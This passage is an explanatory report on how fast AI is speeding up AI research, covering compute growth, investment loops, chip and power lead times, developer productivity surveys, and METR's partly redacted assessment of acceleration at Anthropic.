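- In the nanoGPT contest, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5× a year. METR counted five contributions from AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total. Progress has been steadier since September 2025, possibly because some participants used AI without saying so.
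- In a similar contest for recognising small images, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Earlier records had included improvements of that size.

The other series are less informative about AI research. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace, and a language model is credited in only one of its updates. Nobody has beaten the record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since October 2023. The speed of one commercial optimisation program is published only once a year, so its next release could still show a jump.

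METR calls the result somewhat puzzling. Faster algorithms are easy to check, so AI systems should be well suited to finding them, and researchers reported in January 2026 that a simple model had improved on the state of the art in all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on finding security flaws than on improving public algorithms. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Claude models help with developing frontier language models, which could slow outsiders without slowing the company.

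Part of the answer may be that agents run out of ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which agents tried to speed up nanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and further spending on them kept producing gains for longer. Agents like these would speed up a project at first but barely change its long-run rate of improvement.

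The public record would also look flat if the leading companies were making discoveries faster and keeping them secret, which METR considers quite plausible. These companies have the most capable models and the most chips for testing ideas, and they benefit more from a method that halves the cost of training if they don't publish it.

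## How fast does computing power grow, and can it continue?

Computing power is easier to measure than algorithms because a data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity is much harder to hide than a training method. Published growth rates still differ, mostly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. It estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of that capacity. Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2022 and about 790,000 in the same quarter of 2024.

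Growth has slowed since that surge. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. Some figures suggest a further slowdown, but the change is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest chips, Rubin. By contrast, the capacity of the Google TPUs shipped by the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

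These figures count arithmetic operations, but the number of AI agents the chips can run also depends on the speed of their memory and of the connections between them. When Epoch AI accounted for these factors, it found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The number of AI researchers a company can run may therefore be growing faster than its capacity to train models.

Training compute outgrew the supply of chips partly because training runs got longer. Epoch AI found that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplied by the 3.3-fold growth in chips, this gives 4.6-fold growth, most of the fivefold total. Leading developers have also taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

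The largest sites have grown at a similar pace. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Why growing compute is ambiguous evidence

A company with more chips can run more agents and more experiments, so growing compute strengthens the self-improvement loop. But more compute would produce better models even if AI systems contributed nothing to research, so rapid improvement alone does not show that self-improvement is happening.

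*From AGI to ASI* divides the growth of compute into two parts. Better hardware has increased the compute a dollar buys by about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Together these give almost fourfold growth a year. The hardware trend began long before AI was useful, so it can be explained without AI systems doing research. If AI greatly sped up chip design, compute per dollar should grow faster than its long-run rate.

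Growth in spending is harder to interpret because revenue from current AI systems funds part of it, and investors betting on revenue from later systems fund another part.

### The loop through money

A company with a better model attracts more customers, uses their payments to buy more chips, and uses the chips to help train an even better model. This loop doesn't require AI systems to do any research. If the company also spends some of the money on experiments and research agents, the loop speeds up algorithmic progress too.

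Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment pays for most of their spending. For now, then, the loop depends largely on investors' expectations, with investors funding more capable models before customers do. This makes the loop faster than if companies had to wait for profits, but also easier to break, because investors can lose confidence while the models are still improving.

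The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have had more cash to draw on, but their spending is catching up with it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. These five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

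An AI company can triple its revenue every year for only a few years by winning a larger share of what businesses already spend. At that rate, a company with revenue of $50 billion would reach $1.35 trillion after three years and about $12 trillion after five, which is more than a third of what the American economy produces today. Long before that, AI would have to make the whole economy more productive, and there is little sign of this in the data so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

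### How weak loops add up

The definition of self-sustaining acceleration used for software holds computing power fixed, so it excludes the money loop, in which AI's earnings buy more chips. Economists who include this loop hold only outside inputs fixed, such as the number of human researchers. Under their definition, the money loop and the research loop might together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

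*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models innovation as a network in which fields of research speed one another up and higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this result into a sum. Suppose that 1% more training compute, or 1% better algorithms, raises capability by 1%, and that 1% more capability brings in 0.3% more money for chips. Suppose also that 1% more chips for experiments and agents eventually improves algorithms by 0.75%. Multiplying the elasticities along each loop gives its strength:

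| Loop | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| Better algorithms make AI systems better at finding algorithms | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Capability brings in money, which buys training chips, which raise capability | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Capability brings in money, which buys research chips, which improve algorithms and so capability | 0.3 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.225 |
| Total | 1.025 |

Each loop alone is well below the threshold of one, but their total is just above it, so progress accelerates. If 1% more capability brought in only 0.25% more money, the total would be 0.94 and progress would slow. The outcome can therefore depend on how strongly investors and customers respond to better models, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on the strength of that response.

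In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated output then becomes infinite within six years, even with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The 5% is the most interesting part, because it suggests that a small amount of automation elsewhere can make up for a software loop that is too weak by itself. But complete automation of software research is a very large assumption, and the simulation is better evidence that loops reinforce one another than it is for the six-year timeline.

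The sum also only shows whether progress would eventually accelerate. How soon that happens depends on how long each loop takes, and two of the three loops in the table have to wait for chips.

### How long the hardware takes

A new chip goes through several stages before it can run a model, and each has its own delay.

- **Design.** OpenAI's Jalapeño took nine months, which the company called a record. Most chips presumably take longer.
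- **Production in existing factories.** Adapting the factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, by Forethought's estimate.
- **New factories.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years for building one.
- **Memory.** High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, was one of the main bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other was advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Memory makers can expand existing plants, but if a shortage calls for a new factory, the same three to five years apply.
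- **Electricity.** In the United States, a request for a large grid connection takes more than 55 months. The largest sites have grown far faster than this would allow, so their developers must have found power in other ways, for example by building where a connection already exists.

Some of these stages can overlap. A cloud company can apply for power and construct the building while engineers are still designing the chips.

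Computing power can grow fast despite the long delays in building chip factories. If companies began building more factories every year, more would open every year, each about four years after construction began. But the chips arriving in 2027 result from decisions that companies made before they knew what the models of 2026 could do. If a sudden advance in AI persuaded chip makers to start twice as many factories today, the extra chips would appear between late 2029 and late 2031. In the same three to five years, a software loop that trained a new model every three months could repeat 12 to 20 times.

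Better chip designs take effect faster than new factories, but more slowly than better software. Suppose a company started the past year with 100 units of computing capacity and grew at the world's rate, to 260. If all the chips it added had been twice as fast, it would have finished with 420 units instead of 260, about 62% more. Software that made every chip, old and new, twice as productive would have doubled its capacity at once.

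Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research for other reasons too. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes between specialists without appearing in training data, and researchers have to test new hardware physically. AI companies also know their own software research best, so they can automate it most easily.

The chip loops may nevertheless be stronger than the software loop once they start. Historically, each doubling of research effort on hardware has produced roughly five doublings in the compute a dollar buys, compared with Forethought's estimate of 1.2 doublings for software. Some of the hardware gains came from spending on laboratories and equipment, which AI researchers would not supply, and chips are now closer to their physical limits. Forethought still thinks each doubling of hardware research effort would produce more than one doubling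 in the compute a dollar buys.

### The dispute over a slowdown after 2027

Some of the growth in training compute has come from sources that will run out, such as longer training runs. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach this length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. A developer that wants to use each model to build the next also has a reason to keep its runs short. If runs stop getting longer and the supply of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, training compute will also grow 2.6-fold a year, unless the leading developers take an even larger share of the chips.

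AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company could own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A company that starts with 10% and grows fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.6-fold, would reach 40% in a little over three years and 100% about two years later. OpenAI's published plans for electricity already imply slower growth, of about 2.5-fold a year until 2027.

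Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts slower growth in training compute, based on how investors are likely to behave. They could in principle pay for a training run hundreds of times larger than any so far, but nobody knows what it would earn, so they are more likely to expand in steps and check the returns after each one. The steps get longer because larger projects take longer to finish. If each step multiplies compute by ten, compute grows 3.2-fold a year with two-year steps but only 2.2-fold with three-year steps.

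*Slowdown After 2028* gives a starker forecast, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. An increase as large as that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Growth of fivefold a year would fall to 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, close to the rate at which chips get cheaper. In effect, spending would level off, and compute would grow only because hardware improved.

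Toby Ord, who expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027, is more concerned with how much capability each extra unit of compute adds. Recent progress has relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which he argues is up to about a million times less efficient than pretraining. A model learns something from every word it predicts in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord also points out that when a model does better by thinking for longer, somebody has to pay for the extra thinking on every use. If he is right, each further gain costs more, and investors have less reason to pay for it.

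Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. An expensive way of reaching a new capability may therefore become affordable quickly. The fall in price does not make reinforcement learning itself more efficient.

The main projection that growth can continue is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concludes that neither chips nor electricity is likely to stop training compute from growing at current rates before 2030. At those rates, training runs would become 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and chip production could support runs 100,000 times as large. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, makes the bolder near-term projection that the leading company will use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, with revenue and costs both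 tripling each year. Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost about $320 billion.

The forecasts are closer together than they seem, at least until 2030. Taking Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 as the starting point, several growth rates give these results:

| Growth of the largest training run | Compute in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
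| --- | --- | --- |
| 5× a year throughout | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 78,000 times |
| 3.3× a year throughout | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 times |
| 2.6× a year throughout | 6 × 10²⁸ | 3,000 times |
| 5× a year until 2027, then 1.5× | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2,100 times |

Annual growth could slow from fivefold to 3.3-fold and still produce the 10,000-fold increase. Even with the sharp slowdown in the last row, a training run would be about 84 times as large as Grok 4's. The slowdown would matter more after 2030, when growth of 1.5-fold a year would take almost six years to produce another tenfold increase.

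Training data could also become scarce. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that there would be enough for training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The lower figure is below the 10,000-fold projection, though models can generate some of their own training data.

The safety report's conclusion applies "if investment is sustained", which the sceptics doubt. Neither side claims that engineers cannot build the necessary factories and power stations by 2030. Local opposition adds some risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The Economist also counted $85 billion worth of cancelled projects over three years, roughly the cost of two or three sites like New Carlisle. On the evidence up to November 2026, the supply of chips is growing more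 slowly than in 2023, but its growth has not clearly slowed further. Growth looks more likely to fall to between 2.5- and 3.3-fold a year than to stay at fivefold or fall early to 1.5-fold.

### Slower compute as a test

A slowdown in the growth of training compute would help to show what drives AI progress. Suppose effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year, with training compute growing fivefold and algorithms improving threefold. If training compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year and capability keeps rising at the same pace, algorithms must now be improving about tenfold a year. If progress depends mainly on chips, it would slow down instead, as it does in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

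Continued rapid progress would be strong evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, but it would not show that AI systems were responsible. The company might have hired many more people, bought better data or found a new training method, as happened with reasoning models. Evidence for self-improvement would be stronger if progress kept speeding up while staff numbers stayed steady and AI systems produced a growing share of the improvements.

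A fair version of this test has to use the compute of the companies at the frontier, because a slowdown in the wider supply may not reach them. Something like this test happened after 2023, when growth in new chip capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's measures of capability then rose faster, but OpenAI's own computing power was still growing about fourfold a year.

Those companies could also hide a slowdown for some time. A company that spends only a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could make its largest run up to ten times bigger by moving chips from experiments to training, without buying more. That is enough for about 17 months of growth at the old rate. Its models would keep improving while it tested fewer ideas, and the harm would appear only in later models. Observers would therefore learn little about the strength of the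 loop from progress in the first year of a slowdown. They would learn much more from progress in the third year, particularly if the company also published how it had divided its chips between experiments, agents and training.

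## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

An AI system can make one part of a researcher's work many times faster and still barely change how fast a company's models improve. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. Coding then takes 5% of a week instead of 40%, so the same work takes 65% of a week and the researcher can do about 1.5 times as much. The company gains less, because it still has the same number of chips for experiments. Estimates of AI's effect on research therefore depend heavily on whether they describe a task, a person or a company.

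### Timing developers at work

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed that it had. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

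METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents more data on developers, collected with newer tools. The results now leaned towards a speed-up, but the method no longer worked well because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The new data therefore probably understate the benefit.

A survey avoids this difficulty but again relies on self-assessment. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the change in the *value* of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before. Someone who produces nine charts in the time that three used to take works three times as fast, but the six extra charts may not matter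 much.

Participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another but could still be inaccurate. METR is cautious about the size of the gains, partly because its own staff gave lower figures than other participants. The March 2025 estimate also covers roughly the period in which the trial measured a slowdown, although the people and tasks were different.

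### From a faster researcher to a faster company

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates how much the company's overall progress would speed up if AI were as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Its best guess is that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast.

These two numbers imply that 1% more research labour adds about 0.4% to the pace of progress, slightly more than the third of a per cent that Ho and Whitfill guessed from company spending. If the same relationship held for larger and smaller gains, it would give these results:

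| Gain in research labour | Pace of AI progress |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.75 times |
| 12 times | 2.7 times |

The relationship is a guess, and it may not hold for a gain as large as twelvefold. If it is right, people can disagree about the gain in labour by a factor of six while disagreeing about the pace of progress by only a factor of two. AI would have to raise research labour about 5.6-fold to double a company's pace of progress.

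### Counting code

The most quoted figures that AI companies publish about their own use of AI concern code. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher share. Neither figure shows how much faster the work went, since an engineer who dictates every line to Claude and checks it carefully might save very little time.

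Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not only suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. The company warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

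Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain (Kwa, 2026). Under standard economic assumptions, he calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves, if lines of code are as valuable as before and no more verbose. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

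Kwa's conclusion seems to conflict with the example at the start of this section, in which coding eight times as fast raised output only 1.5 times. But the researcher in that example produced only 1.5 times as much code, whereas Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much. People presumably would not keep producing extra code unless it was worth something to them.

How much the eightfold increase in code raised research output depends on how code combines with other work. If every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, eight times the code means eight times the research. In a milder case, a researcher still spends a third of the time on code but gets eight times as much of it, and each 1% of extra code adds a third of 1% to research output. Output then doubles, because the cube root of eight is two.

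The assumption about quality matters most. If eight times the lines contain only four times as much useful code, the milder case gives a gain of 1.6. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025. An agent may also write a long program where a person would have reused an old one. The figure is also for engineers, and a researcher who mainly designs experiments may gain less. Kwa's argument strongly suggests that coding agents have had some effect, but it doesn't establish a doubling.

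### What staff say about themselves

Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025. They said they could hand up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones, entirely to Claude, according to Shibu (2025) in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Later surveys asked how much more people achieved with AI. The forum post *wunan's Shortform* discusses the late-2025 results for heavy users, The Decoder reports the March 2026 results, and The Indian Express reports results from informal polls on the company's Slack.

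| Date | Who answered | Gain they reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | Heavy users of Claude | Median of 2 times, mean above 3 |
| March 2026 | 130 employees, about Mythos Preview | Median of 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Employees, about Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Employees, about the best internal model | About 12 times on average |

The groups and questions differed, so the rows don't form a proper series. Anthropic thinks the true figure for March was below four. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and objected that its survey had too small a sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards the October polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the company. The rise from two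 to twelve probably reflects more useful models, even if every number in the table is too high.

### Rating the work itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published measures for tracking the pace of AI development (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). One of them, the R&D Automation Index, rates how independently Claude carries out the company's AI research. By this index, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

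If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any of people's time and didn't help with the rest, each person could get through about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). Supervision would reduce the gain from that 26%, but Claude also assists with much of the remaining work. If the model rating the work was biased towards models in its own family, it would overstate the share in both months. The rise would still be real unless this bias grew over the six months, which someone outside the company can't check.

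OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements, which also showed that people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

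OpenAI also measures its agents' time horizons on real internal tasks. In September, the writer Ramez Naam read the results as flat. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data up to October, finds that the task length at 80% success has grown, but far more slowly since June than METR's time horizons or the AI 2027 scenario would suggest. Naam argues that benchmarks select tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

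Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of project that a company can hand over to an agent, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of research. People tend to give better agents harder work, so a success rate on real tasks can stay flat while the agents improve. An agent can also save its users a great deal of time without finishing long tasks alone. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of public models, which found that progress in the skills AI research requires is fast and increasingly difficult to measure.

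### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures describe the work that goes into a model, but METR tried to measure how fast the models themselves improved. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

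thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents, and records of how algorithmic efficiency had changed. METR did not have free access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out.

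METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In the year to October 2026, they rose about as much as in the previous two years.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the unpublished evidence. Most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The team had not expected such a speed-up. Good ideas get harder to find and much of past progress came from growing compute, so a marked acceleration would require some other input to have grown very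 fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic used more compute each year, but steady growth in compute adds about the same number of points every year, so it cannot explain why scores began to rise faster. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, as on Epoch's index, the extra 14 points a year would require compute's yearly growth factor to be roughly nine times as large, for example 43-fold instead of fivefold. METR had the company's figures and would almost certainly have noticed such a change. Outsiders do not know Anthropic's training compute and could not have ruled it out.

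### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these could not explain why it has lasted so long. The interviews and surveys are also consistent with a doubling caused by AI, though METR found them hard to interpret.

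If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times. By Redwood Research's conversion, that would take an almost fourfold gain in research labour, which Redwood had thought very unlikely for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later internal models may be much more useful, progress may depend more on labour than Redwood assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because AI already gave researchers some help before October 2025, so its total effect compared with having no AI would be larger than the acceleration since then.

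Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helps mostly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who interprets METR's conclusions as meaning that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The acceleration therefore supports the claim that AI contributes substantially to AI research, though that research is still well short of full automation.

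### What METR could not publish

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

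McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave almost no public evidence for the 80% figure. The 1.9 figure is easier to check because METR published the chart of scores behind it, and other people have tried to interpret that chart differently.

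METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It may overstate the acceleration if it gives too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The AECI also concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Naam found the same gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI, so the doubling METR found and the slow growth he found could both be correct.

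METR may understate the acceleration if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if automating more of the research speeds up progress again. The AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### A jump or a steeper line

The measured acceleration depends on the chosen start date. Anthropic published its own estimates when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, in those estimates, the trend rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times, if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5. It rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times, if the break came one model later, at Opus 4.6. Moving the break by one model more than doubled the estimate because so few models came after it.

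Mythos Preview was responsible for much of this. It scored roughly 8 points more than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, while the old trend would have added 2.6 points in that time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several explanations that involve no lasting change of pace: the score might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been behind and caught up, or it might have increased training compute unusually sharply for this one model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

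A one-off jump of 5.4 points would raise a year's progress from 15.5 points to about 21, or 1.35 times the old rate. METR's trend is 29 points a year, so the jump would leave about 8 points unexplained. Models finished after Mythos Preview are therefore the best test. If the jump had explained all of the faster progress, their scores would have gone back to rising at the old rate from a higher level.

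The Indian Express lists three unreleased models from this period, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and accepts that a jump alone does not fit the scores, but a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits them quite well.

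The two descriptions imply different gains for Anthropic in the following year. A lasting trend of 1.9 times the old rate would give about 29 points, while a jump followed by a trend of 1.63 times the old rate would give about 25. Both are well above the old rate of 15 to 16, so the choice between them affects the size of the acceleration more than whether there was one. METR's confidence interval does not account for such choices. When METR varied the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

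### Why the public index looks steadier

Progress looks much steadier when judged by public models alone. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. The last clear acceleration in the index came earlier, and Epoch AI traced it to reasoning models.

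Part of the difference arises because Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, while METR tracks one company's best model. A company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier until it catches up. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year and a company closes a 6-point gap in that time, the company gains 21 points, or 1.4 times as much, even though the frontier has not sped up.

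Unreleased models explain another part. thezvi notes that, from public models alone, one can argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. The estimate in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, grew as scores came in. The card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's own figure is 1.9, and Infobae reports that METR attributes the difference to its including new models that Anthropic has not released. All three figures lie within METR's range, so the increase from 1.5 to 1.9 is poor evidence that the acceleration was itself increasing.

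METR also ran its analysis with models from all developers and got an acceleration of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing it with them gives a distorted picture of its progress. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, but the second would leave it mostly intact.

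For someone without access to Anthropic's data, an acceleration of 1.4 to 1.7 times is easier to defend than a doubling. The higher figure depends on the unreleased models, and METR's broader judgement depends on evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. There is no comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's acceleration is typical. If the other leading companies have sped up as much, the best public models should soon improve faster too, unless those companies withhold their best models.

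### Where Anthropic places itself

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions at 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

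Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

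In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, saying in a comment that thezvi quotes that it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

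On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic changed its position, saying in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

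Neither document adds a new measurement of the speed-up. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. If that analysis gave the scores with and without the unreleased models, and explained the choice of October 2025 as the break, outsiders could test the doubling without learning how Anthropic achieved it.

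## Is the loop strong enough today?

Even if AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, the loop may be too weak to sustain itself. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace keeps rising after a company stops adding people and chips.

Suppose a company's models gained 15 points on a capability index in one year and 29 the next, roughly as Anthropic's did, and the company then froze its staff and its computing power. Its progress could continue in several ways:

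| Points gained in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fading progress | 15 | 29 | 22 | 17 |
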